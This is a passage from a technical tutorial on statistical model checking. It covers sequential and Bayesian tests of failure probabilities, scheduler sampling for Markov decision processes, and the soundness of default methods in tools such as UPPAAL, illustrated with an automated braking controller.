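The Darling-Robbins test in the table belongs to the third group. It tracks the difference between the number of failures and the number expected at the threshold, and stops when this difference crosses a curved boundary. The boundary must grow faster than √n, or chance alone would eventually make the difference cross it. If p is not at the threshold, the difference moves away from zero in proportion to n, so it will eventually cross any boundary that grows more slowly than n. The Darling-Robbins boundary grows roughly as √(n · log n), which meets both conditions.

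Its assumed distance is a guess that affects only the test's speed, and a poor guess slows it only slightly. Reijsbergen and colleagues also tried the Azuma test, whose boundary grows faster. With the correct guess of 0.001 it needed only 3.8 million runs, but with a guess of 0.01 or 0.1 it never finished within the 60-second time limit.

Gyori and Paulin (2014), in *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, prove an upper bound on the average length of a similar test whose samples come from a Markov chain and so depend on one another. As with independent runs, the bound is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance from the true value to the threshold. A system exactly at the threshold has no finite bound. The test checks the data only at widely spaced times, each a fixed percentage later than the last, because every check uses up part of the permitted error.

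Confidence sequences give another test of this type. Their intervals stay valid however often the engineer checks them, so she can sample until the whole interval is on one side of 0.02. The verdict is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever p is.

The confidence sequence is closely related to Wald's test. Setting β to zero in Wald's test removes the lower boundary and changes the upper one to 1/α, or 20, so the test can reject a candidate value of p but never accept it. The confidence sequence applies such a test to every candidate at once. It compares each candidate's likelihood with the likelihood averaged over all values of p, as a Bayes factor does, instead of with the likelihood of a single alternative. Fischer and Ramdas's correction for overshoot extends to confidence sequences and can make them narrower.

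The freedom to check and stop at any time costs runs. To rule out a failure probability of 0.02 or more when no run fails, the engineer needs

- 149 runs if she fixes the number in advance,
- 291 with Wald's test and a region from 0.01 to 0.02, and
- 451 with the confidence sequence.

If 1.2% of runs continued to end in a collision, the confidence sequence would need about 4,500 runs to show that the controller meets the requirement, while Wald's test would need about 1,700. The confidence sequence is worth the extra runs if p might be anywhere near 0.02, because Wald's test with this region does not limit the probability of wrongly rejecting a controller whose p is between 0.01 and 0.02.

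## Bayesian tests and interval estimates

A 95% confidence level is a property of the procedure, not the probability that this particular controller meets its requirement. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, but it requires the engineer to choose a probability distribution for p, called the prior, before the first run. Combining the prior with the results of the runs gives the posterior, which is the distribution of p given those results.

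### From prior to posterior

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density at each value u by the probability of the observed runs if p were u, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. For k failures in n runs, that probability is uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The Beta distribution with parameters a and b has a density proportional to uᵃ⁻¹(1 − u)ᵇ⁻¹, so the multiplication only adds exponents:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

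The parameters a and b of the Beta prior act like counts of failures and clean runs from before the test. After k failures in n runs, the posterior mean of the failure probability p is (a + k)/(a + b + n). When nothing is known about p beforehand, the usual choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

With a uniform prior, 12 collisions in 1,000 braking runs give a posterior of Beta(13, 989), with mean 0.0130. The posterior probability that p is at most 0.02 is 0.963. The central 95% credible interval is 0.0069 to 0.0208, close to the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.0062 to 0.0209. The upper limits nearly coincide because the Clopper-Pearson limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(13, 988), whose second parameter is only one less than the posterior's.

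### Sampling until the Bayes factor is large enough

*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) gives one algorithm for thresholds and one for estimates. The threshold algorithm uses the Bayes factor B, the probability of the data if the requirement holds divided by their probability if it does not. Many values of p satisfy the requirement, so the numerator is the average probability of the data over those values, weighted by the prior. The denominator is the same kind of average over the values that violate the requirement. The Bayes factor also equals the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, which makes it easy to compute.

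The user picks a number T above 1. After every run the algorithm recomputes B. It accepts if B is above T, rejects if B is below 1/T, and otherwise draws another run. Unlike the sequential probability ratio test, it has no indifference region.

For the braking controller, the posterior odds are 0.963/0.037, or about 26 to 1. The uniform prior gives a 2% chance that the requirement is met, so the prior odds are 1 to 49 and the Bayes factor is about 26 × 49, or 1,270. With T = 1,000, the threshold that Zuliani and colleagues use, the engineer would accept that the controller meets the requirement. If a collision had occurred every 83 runs, the algorithm would have accepted at run 660.

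A Bayes factor of 1,270 measures how far the data shifted the odds. The probability that the controller is unsafe is 3.7%, not 1 in 1,270, and the 3.7% holds only under the uniform prior.

### How the answer depends on the prior

Here are the same 1,000 runs under four priors. Beta(1, 99) is optimistic, with a mean of 1% and the weight of 100 runs. Beta(4, 96) is sceptical, with a mean of 4% and the same weight. Beta(20, 480) also has a mean of 4% but carries the weight of 500 runs, and might come from tests of an earlier version of the controller.

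| Prior | Probability of p ≤ 0.02 before | Probability after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2% | 96.3% | 1,270 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 86% | 98.5% | 11 |
| Beta(4, 96) | 14% | 92.5% | 77 |
| Beta(20, 480) | 0.3% | 38% | 200 |

The posterior is fairly stable as long as the prior weighs much less than the data, but the Bayes factor is sensitive to the prior even then. The optimist ends up the most confident of the four, yet has the smallest Bayes factor and would have to keep sampling with T = 1,000. This is because, if the controller violates the requirement, the optimist expects p to be only slightly above 0.02, and 12 collisions in 1,000 runs are weak evidence against that. Under the uniform prior, the average controller that violates the requirement collides in 51% of runs, and the data rule out a rate that high.

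Zuliani and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is subjective, but argue that it matters little in practice because runs take little compute and enough of them will outweigh even a poor prior. The exception is a prior that gives some range of p zero probability, which no amount of data can correct. However, a sequential algorithm stops as early as it can, when the prior still has the most influence.

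*Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) presents EPIK, a method for setting informative priors on the transition probabilities of Markov models. EPIK uses experts' knowledge of system-wide properties, since experts may know more about a whole system's behaviour than about single transitions.

### Sampling until an interval holds enough probability

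For an estimate, the user chooses a half-width ε and a probability c. After each run, the second algorithm places an interval of width 2ε around the posterior mean, shifting it if necessary to keep it between 0 and 1. It stops once the posterior probability inside the interval exceeds c. This eventually happens with probability one, because the posterior's variance is at most 1/(n + a + b) and so shrinks towards zero.

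Zuliani and colleagues tested both algorithms mainly on the car-engine fuel controller from earlier, which must not cut the fuel for a full second. The model is an example that comes with Simulink, a widely used simulation tool. They added random one-second faults to three sensors and varied the average time between faults. The controller compensates for one faulty sensor but shuts the engine down if two fail together. Both algorithms used a uniform prior, with T = 1,000 for the tests, and ε = 0.01 and c = 0.99 for the estimates. In the table, p is the probability of violating the formula.

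| Mean seconds between faults, by sensor | Estimated p | Runs to test p ≤ 0.1 | Runs to test p ≤ 0.01 | Runs to estimate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.644 | 8 (reject) | 2 (reject) | 15,205 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.147 | 710 (reject) | 8 (reject) | 8,331 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.016 | 44 (accept) | 1,626 (reject) | 1,121 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.004 | 44 (accept) | 239 (accept) | 227 |

The longest test took 67 minutes on a desktop computer, including about a second to compute the Bayes factors. Priors concentrated near the true value reduced the 710 runs to 255 and the 1,626 runs to 1,463. However, those priors came from running the estimation algorithm on the same system, and the counts exclude the runs it used.

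Zuliani and colleagues compare their estimates with the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which they say requires 23,026 runs in every row. That number covers errors in only one direction, and covering both requires 26,492. In the last row, the Bayesian algorithm needs about a hundredth as many runs, but classical methods achieve most of the same saving. The Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 16,700 runs in the worst case, not far above the 15,205 of the first row. In the last row, none of the 227 runs failed and the reported interval was 0 to 0.02. A classical one-sided test needs 228 runs without a failure to show at 99% confidence that p is at most 0.02. The advantage of the Bayesian algorithm is that it can continue after a failed run, while this classical test has to start again with a new plan.

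Kim and colleagues repeated the study with faults every 3, 7 and 8 seconds and estimated p at about 0.114 instead of 0.644. The nominal settings were the same, so the two models probably differed in some other way, which no statistical guarantee would reveal. Because p was so close to 0.1, the Bayes factor test with T = 10 wrongly accepted p ≤ 0.1 in four of five trials, after 42 runs on average. With T = 1,000 it did so in one of five, after about 4,000 runs on average.

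### What the error bounds cover

Zuliani and colleagues prove that the test errs with probability at most 1/T, whatever the prior. That bound is 0.1% here, so an error in one of five trials is surprising. Their proof follows the argument for Wald's test, with the Bayes factor in place of the likelihood ratio.

Wald's test for the braking controller represented a violation of the requirement by the single value p = 0.03, whereas the Bayesian test treats p as drawn at random from the part of the prior above 0.02. The theorem limits the average error over all such values. Under the uniform prior, nearly all of them are far above 0.02, where controllers are easy to reject, so the average error can be very small even if the test often accepts controllers with p just above 0.02.

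The braking example shows how large the error can be. With no collisions, the test with T = 1,000 accepts after 151 runs. A controller with p just above 0.02 has a 4.7% chance of completing those runs without a collision, and a further 2.5% chance of having one collision by then and passing at run 239. These two routes alone give a 7% chance of a wrong acceptance. The T = 1,000 test appears fifty times as strict as a classical test with a 5% error limit, but it requires only 151 clean runs where the classical test requires 149.

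Because the prior odds are 1 to 49, the two boundaries also require very different posterior probabilities. The test accepts once the probability of meeting the requirement exceeds 95.3%, but rejects only once the probability of violating it exceeds 99.998%. If p is close enough to 0.02, the test will usually accept, because the acceptance boundary is nearer and chance variation tends to reach it first. An engineer who wants posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 before accepting has to set the acceptance boundary at 49,000, which takes at least 341 clean runs to reach.

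The problem grows as the requirement becomes stricter. Wang, Komuravelli and colleagues (2011), in *Analog Circuit Verification by Statistical Model Checking*, applied the test to an operational amplifier, a common building block of analog circuits, with random manufacturing variation. They wanted at least 95% of circuits to meet each specification. With a uniform prior and T = 1,000, the test rejected one specification, which about 83% of circuits met, after 31 simulations. After 77 simulations, it accepted the specifications that every circuit met. Their conventional analysis used 1,000 simulations.

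When the requirement was 99.9%, the test accepted it after 693 simulations without a failure. The posterior probability that the circuit meets this requirement is only 50%. The Bayes factor exceeds 1,000 because the uniform prior gave the requirement only a 0.1% probability of being met. A circuit that fails twice as often as the requirement permits would still pass all 693 simulations a quarter of the time.

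For the interval algorithm, Zuliani and colleagues prove an error bound of

(1 − c)π / (c(1 − π)),

where π is the prior probability of the reported interval. With c = 0.99 and a uniform prior, an interval of width 0.02 has π = 0.02, and the bound is 0.02%. This cannot be the share of intervals that miss p. The algorithm stops when barely more than 99% of the posterior is inside the interval, so if p really came from the prior, about 1% of intervals would miss it. The proof applies the Bayes factor theorem to the hypothesis that p lies in the reported interval, but the theorem requires a hypothesis fixed before the runs, and the interval depends on their results.

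### The dispute over coverage

If p is drawn from the prior, Bayesian intervals contain it with at least the stated probability, no matter how the engineer decides when to stop sampling. Clopper-Pearson intervals do not have this guarantee. But the Bayesian guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so it does not meet Budde and colleagues' definition of soundness.

The interval algorithm does fall short at some values. Take ε = 0.01, c = 0.99, a uniform prior and a true p of 0.0201. The algorithm can stop with the interval from 0 to 0.02, which just misses p, at several points:

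- at run 227 with no failures (probability 1.0%),
- at run 329 with one failure (0.6%), or
- at run 417 with two (0.4%).

These add up to 2%, twice the error that c = 0.99 suggests, and later stopping points add more. Zuliani and colleagues reply that weak priors typically give good coverage even in small samples, and that with enough runs their intervals agree with bell-curve intervals. The second point is weak, since bell-curve intervals are themselves unsound. Reijsbergen and colleagues similarly object that the Bayesian test's prior affects whether the verdict is correct as well as how many runs the test needs.

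The appropriate guarantee depends on whether the prior describes anything real. A manufacturer that has tested hundreds of similar controllers could base a prior on their failure rates, and an average over that prior would then predict how often its verdicts are wrong. A uniform prior has no such basis, since it implies that half of all braking controllers crash in most of their runs, which nobody expects. For a single safety-critical system, a guarantee that holds for every p is safer.

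An engineer can still use a Bayesian rule if she first calculates how often it would accept a controller with p = 0.021 or 0.03. She can do this before running the simulator, because the verdict depends only on the number of runs and which of them fail. If the rule would accept such controllers too often, she can raise T or add an indifference region. Wang, Zuliani and colleagues (2014) include a Bayes factor test with such a region in *SReach*, a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

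## Systems with choices that no probability governs

So far, every uncertain event in the braking simulation has had a probability. Now suppose the obstacle is another car, whose driver may brake or swerve when the road narrows. Nobody can say how often drivers do either, and they may behave differently once they notice an automated car behind them. Computer scientists call such a choice nondeterministic. The failure probability p then has no single value, because it depends on the other driver's choice.

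### Decision processes and schedulers

A Markov decision process is the standard model for systems that mix such choices with chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of available actions for each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair. At every step, someone or something outside the model picks an action, and the next state is drawn from the distribution for that pair. In the example, the actions are "brake" and "swerve", and the randomness comes from road grip and sensor noise.

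A scheduler is a rule that settles all of these choices. Other authors call it a strategy, a policy or an adversary. Once the engineer fixes a scheduler σ, the decision process becomes a Markov chain with an ordinary failure probability p(σ), which the methods for estimating and testing p can handle. Over all schedulers, p(σ) ranges from a minimum, p_min, to a maximum, p_max. The engineer has no control over the other driver, so the braking requirement should be that p_max is at most 0.02. If she could make the choices herself, p_min would be the relevant number, since it measures the best achievable design. (A trained policy already settles the braking controller's own choices, so only the other driver's remain open.)

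A memoryless scheduler bases each choice only on the current state, while a history-dependent one may use everything that has happened so far. Memoryless schedulers are enough to find the maximum and minimum probabilities of eventually reaching some state, but not for every property with a time limit. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) gives an example of this kind. In one state, the system leaves with probability 0.5 under action A and 0.1 under action B. It fails if it leaves at the first step, returns at once and then stays for four steps. A scheduler with memory can pick A first and B afterwards, which gives a failure probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33. A memoryless scheduler has to pick the same action every time, which gives at most 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.07.

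### What a coin flip leaves out

A simulator needs a way to make these choices before it can run. Many tools implicitly pick among the available actions uniformly at random, according to *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the braking car collides in 0.2% of runs if the other driver swerves and in 2.2% if she brakes. A tool that flips a coin estimates

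p = 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.022 = 0.012,

and 12 collisions in 1,000 runs would be a typical result. The one-sided bound of 0.0194 would then show that the controller meets the requirement. That conclusion is correct for a driver who flips coins. Behind a driver who always brakes, the controller fails.

The gap can be far larger when there are many choices. If the other driver makes ten yes-or-no decisions and a crash happens only when she brakes all ten times, deciding by coin flips gives p = 1/1,024, or about 0.001, while the maximum is 1.

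The problem is worse when an opponent makes the choices. In *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) consider a computer virus that spreads through a network with a layer of guarded machines in the middle. A model that gives each route a fixed probability misses the possibility that the virus picks its route to get past the guarded machines.

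### Sampling schedulers with a hash function

To find bad schedulers, one could draw many at random and estimate p(σ) for each. But they are hard to store, because a table with one action per state is as large as the state space that sampling was meant to avoid storing.

Random number generators alone don't solve this. If the simulator draws a new random choice at every step of every run, it is flipping coins again, and no individual scheduler persists from one run to the next. If it reuses one fixed sequence of random choices, the fifth choice is the same in every run, whatever state the system has reached by then. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez instead compute each choice from the state with a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The procedure, called lightweight scheduler sampling, works as follows:

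1. Draw an integer at random. It identifies the scheduler.
2. Start a run. In a state with k available actions, join the integer to the bits that describe the state and hash the result.
3. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to pick the action. If the hash is 90,211 and there are two actions, the remainder is 1, which selects the second action.
4. Draw the next state with a separate random number generator, which gets a new seed for every run.
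5. Repeat the run n times with the same integer to estimate p(σ), then draw another integer.

The same integer always gives the same choice in the same state, so it works like a complete table but takes only a few bytes. For a history-dependent scheduler, the simulator hashes the whole sequence of states. It can update this hash at each step from the previous hash and the current state, without storing the sequence.

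In the example with ten decisions, a sample of 1,000 random schedulers has a 62% chance of including one that brakes all ten times. That scheduler crashes in every run, so the crash is easy to notice. If coin flips made the decisions in each run instead, only about one run in a thousand would crash.

A 32-bit integer can identify about 4.3 billion schedulers. A process with 33 two-way choices has twice that many memoryless schedulers, so some of them cannbe identified. This limit is rarely the main obstacle. In *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014) estimate that a typical implementation can reach around 10¹⁹ schedulers, many orders of magnitude more than anyone samples.

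Hashing the full state works poorly when states are continuous. If the braking simulator records the gap to many decimal places, noise means that the same state rarely occurs in two runs. The hash then produces an unrelated choice each time, so every integer in effect gives the same driver, who chooses at random. The engineer can avoid this by hashing only coarse information, such as the gap rounded to five metres. This limits which schedulers can be sampled, but each is still a possible driver, so a high p(σ) among them is a genuine finding.

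### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose 1,000 schedulers all have a failure probability of p = 0.5, and the engineer runs each one 100 times. The number of failures per scheduler has a standard deviation of 5, and the largest is typically a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is near 0.66. An ordinary 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 66 failures in 100 runs goes from about 0.56 to 0.75, which excludes the true value. As the number of schedulers grows, the highest uncorrected estimate tends to 1 and the lowest to 0, whatever the true probabilities.

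The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability δ by the number of schedulers M. With δ = 0.05 and M = 1,000, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.00005, and all 1,000 are correct together with at least 95% confidence. Hoeffding's margin at 100 runs grows from 0.14 to 0.23, so the interval around 0.66 now includes 0.5. The Šidák correction gives each interval the confidence level (1 − δ)^(1/M), which here permits an error probability of 0.0000513, only slightly more than Bonferroni. It is valid when the estimates are independent, as they are if each scheduler has its own runs.

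Combining the Šidák correction with Hoeffding's bound gives the number of runs per scheduler:

n = ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M))) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, this is 26,492 runs for one scheduler and about 61,000 runs per scheduler for 1,000 schedulers. The number of runs per scheduler grows only with the logarithm of M, but the total for 1,000 schedulers is about 61 million.

A cheaper remedy is to use the first runs only to choose a scheduler, discard them, and estimate p(σ) from fresh runs of the winner. Since the engineer has fixed the scheduler before seeing the new data, an ordinary interval is valid. In the example, another 100 runs would probably bring the estimate back to about 0.5. (An appendix by D'Argenio and colleagues overstates the saving. It says that Bonferroni requires a million times as many runs per candidate when there are a million candidates, but by Hoeffding's formula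 the factor at 95% confidence is less than five.)

An upper bound over a fixed list of schedulers needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose the other driver commits to braking or swerving before each run. The engineer computes a one-sided 95% upper bound for each behaviour and reports the larger. The reported bound can be too low only if the bound for the worse behaviour is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for any number of listed behaviours.

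### Smart sampling

Giving every scheduler the same number of runs wastes most of them on schedulers that are plainly not the worst. The 2014 paper by D'Argenio and colleagues spends the runs in three stages, with a fixed budget per round. With 100,000 runs per round, a search for the highest collision probability goes like this:

- **Explore.** Draw 317 schedulers, since 317 is about √100,000, and run each 317 times. Suppose the highest collision rate is 0.05.
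- **Collect candidates.** Draw 5,000 new schedulers and run each 20 times, because 1/0.05 = 20. Keep every scheduler that collides at least once. One with p = 0.05 survives this stage with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.
- **Refine.** Divide 100,000 new runs equally among the survivors, drop the half with the lowest collision rates, and repeat. The runs per scheduler double each time, until the corrected bound reaches the required precision.

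Let N be the number of runs that a single estimate requires. Testing N schedulers fully would take N² runs. With a budget of N per round, smart sampling takes two preliminary rounds and at most about log₂ N halvings, which reduces the cost by a factor of

N / (2 + log₂ N).

For N = 26,492, the factor is about 1,600. The measured saving on a model of a wireless network protocol was smaller. For each estimate of the probability that the devices' transmissions collide twice, simple sampling had used 4,000 schedulers with 67,937 runs each, or 270 million runs. Smart sampling used 1.2 million.

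It also worked on a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, in which six tourists try to agree on a meeting place. The true minimum probability of meeting was 0.5 within 20 steps and 0.75 within 25, and the estimates were 0.496 and 0.745. For the virus, estimated maxima were at most 0.0083 too high and estimated minima at most 0.0070 too low. The remaining selection effect causes errors in these directions, but they stayed within the stated margin of 0.01.

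D'Argenio and colleagues also combined smart sampling with Wald's sequential test to decide whether any scheduler reaches a threshold probability. In a model of a wired network where the true maximum probability was 0.86, the test took 0.5 seconds for a threshold of 0.5, 3.5 seconds for 0.8 and 737 seconds for 0.85.

### Schedulers that sampling misses

Sampling can prove that some scheduler is at least this bad. It cannot prove that none is worse. If one scheduler in a million is dangerous, 1,000 draws include a dangerous one with probability

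1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001.

It takes about three million draws to have a 95% chance of finding such a scheduler. More runs per scheduler don't raise that chance, since they only make the estimates for schedulers already in the sample more precise.

The guarantees of smart sampling therefore apply only to the scheduler it finds. A confidence level of 99% refers to the error in p(σ) for that scheduler, and D'Argenio and colleagues state that it implies nothing about the distance to the true optimum. On one of their benchmarks, a protocol that recovers by itself from faulty states, the estimates missed the true extremes by more than the stated margin. Similarly, a test for a bad scheduler can show at the stated confidence that one exists, but failing to find one does not show that there is none.

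By the same argument as for percentiles, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the schedulers the hash can produce are worse than the worst of 1,000 random ones. But this gives little assurance against an opponent who doesn't choose a scheduler at random.

### Several objectives at once

When the engineer makes the choices herself, she often has to balance several goals, such as using a satellite as much as possible without draining its battery. She wants to find the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. D'Argenio and colleagues (2026) extend scheduler sampling to this problem.

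Each run of a scheduler yields a value for every goal, so n runs give one confidence interval per goal, and these intervals form a box. The intervals within a box are not independent because they come from the same runs. This rules out the Šidák correction between them, so the method uses Bonferroni throughout. The algorithm then connects the most pessimistic corners of the boxes. With the stated confidence, every trade-off on the resulting line is achievable, but better ones may exist. One version of the algorithm keeps drawing schedulers and converges to the Pareto front from both sides as the number of draws goes to infinity.

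In tests on 40 benchmark cases with a limited budget, the best of three ways to discard weak schedulers was to replace them with newly drawn ones. This method produced the best front in 28 of the 37 cases with a clear winner. Each search used about a million runs, followed by up to a million fresh runs for the final boxes. Starting with 3,333 schedulers at 30 runs each usually beat starting with 100 at 1,000 runs each, so trying more schedulers usually helped more than estimating each one more precisely.

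The table compares a few results with exact model checking. The last column is the factor by which the sampled front would have to improve to cover the true front, so 1 is perfect. The ranges span all the settings tested.

| Model | Goals | States | Exact method | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 2 | 2,560 | 1 s | 1.5–13 s | 1.01–1.08 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
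| Deep-sea treasure, larger | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.3–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |

The bottles model shows how a simple plan can be hard to find. Someone carries bottles from one place to another and, if carrying more than one at a time, risks dropping one at each step. Always carrying a single bottle is an optimal plan, but a random scheduler almost never makes that choice in every state.

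### Learning the transition probabilities

To bound p_max from above, an algorithm has to account for schedulers it has never tried. It can do this by estimating the decision process itself. A scheduler only determines which actions the system takes, so if the algorithm knows roughly where every action leads, it can calculate the best and worst cases over all schedulers. The usual procedure has three steps, which it repeats until the result is precise enough:

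1. Simulate the system and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Turn the counts into confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, with the permitted error divided among them.
3. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the extreme probability from these intervals.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) illustrates the calculation with an action that leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. In five trials, it reaches the goal once and the dead end four times. If each bound is allowed a 0.1 probability of being wrong, Hoeffding's one-sided margin is √(ln(10)/10) = 0.48. This puts the probability of the dead end at 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 or more, and that of the goal at 0.68 or less. After 500 trials, the margin is below 0.05 and the interval for the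 goal is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An older algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would need more than a billion steps before its first update.

Computing these two-sided bounds takes more memory than scheduler sampling, because the algorithm stores counts for every state and action it has visited rather than one integer per scheduler. It also needs some information about the system's structure. In the "grey-box" setting, it is given the number of next states each action can lead to, or which states they are, but not their probabilities. In the "black-box" setting, it is given only a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. Without either kind of information, no guarantee is possible for properties without a time limit. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise,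 and no finite series of tails can show which of these is true.

Structural knowledge makes a large difference in practice. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 benchmark cases with between 7 and 83,153 states. In the grey-box setting, the final interval was narrower than 0.01 in 15 cases. In the black-box setting, it was narrower than 0.1 in only six cases, and in five others the algorithm learned nothing.

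Later work has reduced the number of samples needed. Meggendorfer and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's bound with tighter intervals and allocated none of the permitted error to transitions that cannot affect the answer, which reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100. Repeating the three steps also raises the problem of repeated checking. Ashok and colleagues handle it by allocating half of the permitted error to the first round, a quarter to the second and so on, whereas the six published methods whose proofs do not account for the problem reuse the whole amount in every round. Kueffner and colleagues handle the problem with confidence sequences, and their tool needs on average a fiftieth of the samples the previous best tool needed.

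Even so, these methods need a manageable number of states that recur from run to run, which the braking simulation lacks. To use them, an engineer would have to group the simulation's states into a finite number of classes and widen the bounds to cover the error from the grouping.

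## Choosing and configuring a tool

Most statistical model checkers come with a default statistical method, and many of these defaults are unsound.

The choice of tool depends mainly on whether the user can write the system as a model. Most statistical model checkers generate runs from a model in a particular language, which suits a protocol or a queue. A neural controller usually comes with a simulator that someone else wrote, and translating it into the tool's language takes work and introduces errors.

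| Tool | Models | Properties | Choices without probabilities | Outside simulators and networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPPAAL SMC | Timed and hybrid automata | Reachability within a limit, MITL | Random | Functions from a C library |
| Plasma Lab | Several languages, through plug-ins | BLTL | Scheduler sampling | Simulators, through a plug-in |
| MultiVeStA | Any simulator with an adapter | MultiQuaTEx | Left to the simulator | Any, through the adapter |
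| modes | Modest, JANI | Reachability, expected costs, percentiles | Scheduler sampling | Networks, in a research extension |
| PRISM's simulator | PRISM language | Temporal logic, expected costs | Random, if the model is declared a Markov chain | Models written in Java |
| COSMOS | Stochastic Petri nets | HASL | Not allowed | Simulink models, by translation |
| SMC Storm | JANI | Formulas with a time limit | Random | Robot software, by translation |

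MITL is a temporal logic with time intervals, much like STL, and JANI is a model format shared by several tools. *Cosmos* (Ballarini and Barbot, 2021) describes HASL, which uses an automaton to select the relevant runs and can also compute costs along them.

### What the defaults are

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools. Eight can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of these used a sound method, though three of the five used the wasteful Hoeffding bound. Ten tools can determine the number of runs from a requested precision. Only two of these, Plasma Lab and SBIP, did so soundly, and both used the Hoeffding bound. Most of the others recomputed an interval as runs came in and stopped once it was narrow enough, which invalidates the guarantee.

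| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Requested precision | Evidence of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Clopper-Pearson, recomputed | Version 5.0.0, June 2023; side builds up to July 2026 |
| Plasma Lab | Hoeffding (sound) | Hoeffding (sound) | Version 1.4.4; documentation archived in 2019 |
| MultiVeStA | None | t-interval, recomputed | New adapter software, July 2026 |
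| modes | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Clopper-Pearson, worst case (sound) | Version 3.1.287, 2025 |
| PRISM's simulator | t-interval | t-interval, recomputed | Version 4.8.1, tested in 2024 |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Wald interval, recomputed | Tool paper, 2021 |
| SMC Storm | None | Chen's method (proof incomplete) | Tool paper, 2024 |

The t-interval is the observed mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple comes from Student's t-distribution instead of the normal distribution, to allow for small samples. Like the Wald interval, the t-interval collapses to a single point when no run fails. The survey's entries for COSMOS, MultiVeStA and SMC Storm come from the tools' papers, not from tests of current versions, so an engineer should confirm them before relying on them. An engineer should also check that Plasma Lab still installs, since the survey had to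 use an archived copy of its documentation.

No tool had a sound default for expected costs that worked in general. COSMOS and Plasma Lab applied Hoeffding's inequality when the cost had an obvious maximum. When it didn't, COSMOS used a confidence interval based on the normal distribution, and Plasma Lab returned an estimate with no error bound.

The survey team then changed modes, the simulator in the Modest Toolset. It had used the Hoeffding bound when the user fixed the number of runs and Chen's method when the user requested a precision. Version 3.1.273 introduced the band around the whole distribution for costs, but used Wilson's interval with continuity correction for probabilities, which is not quite sound. Version 3.1.281 made Clopper-Pearson the default. When the user requests a precision, modes now calculates the worst-case number of runs in advance. Users can still supply their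 own list of preferred methods. Budde and colleagues added percentiles and conditional value-at-risk in version 3.1.287, which can also export the band to a spreadsheet.

UPPAAL's documented default has not changed. UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* page still lists 5.0.0 as the current release, along with a development snapshot, 5.1.0-beta6. It limits free use to academic institutions, so a car manufacturer would need a commercial licence.

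A user can often replace an unsound default without changing tools. For example, PRISM offers the APMC method (named after Hérault and colleagues' approximate probabilistic model checking), which computes the number of runs from the Hoeffding bound. APMC needs more runs than the default, but its guarantee holds.

### The braking query in UPPAAL

In UPPAAL, the engineer would model the car as an automaton with the locations Driving, Stopped and Crashed. Differential equations describe how the gap and the speed change while the car is driving. At regular intervals, the automaton reads the gap, adds random sensor noise and calls the network, which she has compiled into a C library. The simplest query for the collision probability is

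`Pr[<=10](<> Car.Crashed)`

The brackets limit each run to ten time units, and `<>` means "eventually". The output is a confidence interval and a histogram of crash times. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* notes that such histograms leave out runs that don't satisfy the formula, which here are the runs without a crash.

With the default settings, α and ε are both 0.05. If the first 72 runs are free of crashes, UPPAAL stops and reports an interval from 0 to 0.05, which does not settle whether p is at most 0.02. A controller with p exactly 0.02 gets through 72 runs without a crash 23% of the time. A smaller ε would narrow the interval but leave the unsound stopping rule in place. The better remedy, which UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* describes, is to put the number of runs inside the brackets:

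`Pr[<=10; 1000](<> Car.Crashed)`

UPPAAL then reports the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval, which is 0.0062 to 0.0209 for 12 crashes. To get the one-sided bound, the engineer can set α to 0.1 beforehand, which leaves 5% on each side, and use only the upper end, 0.0194.

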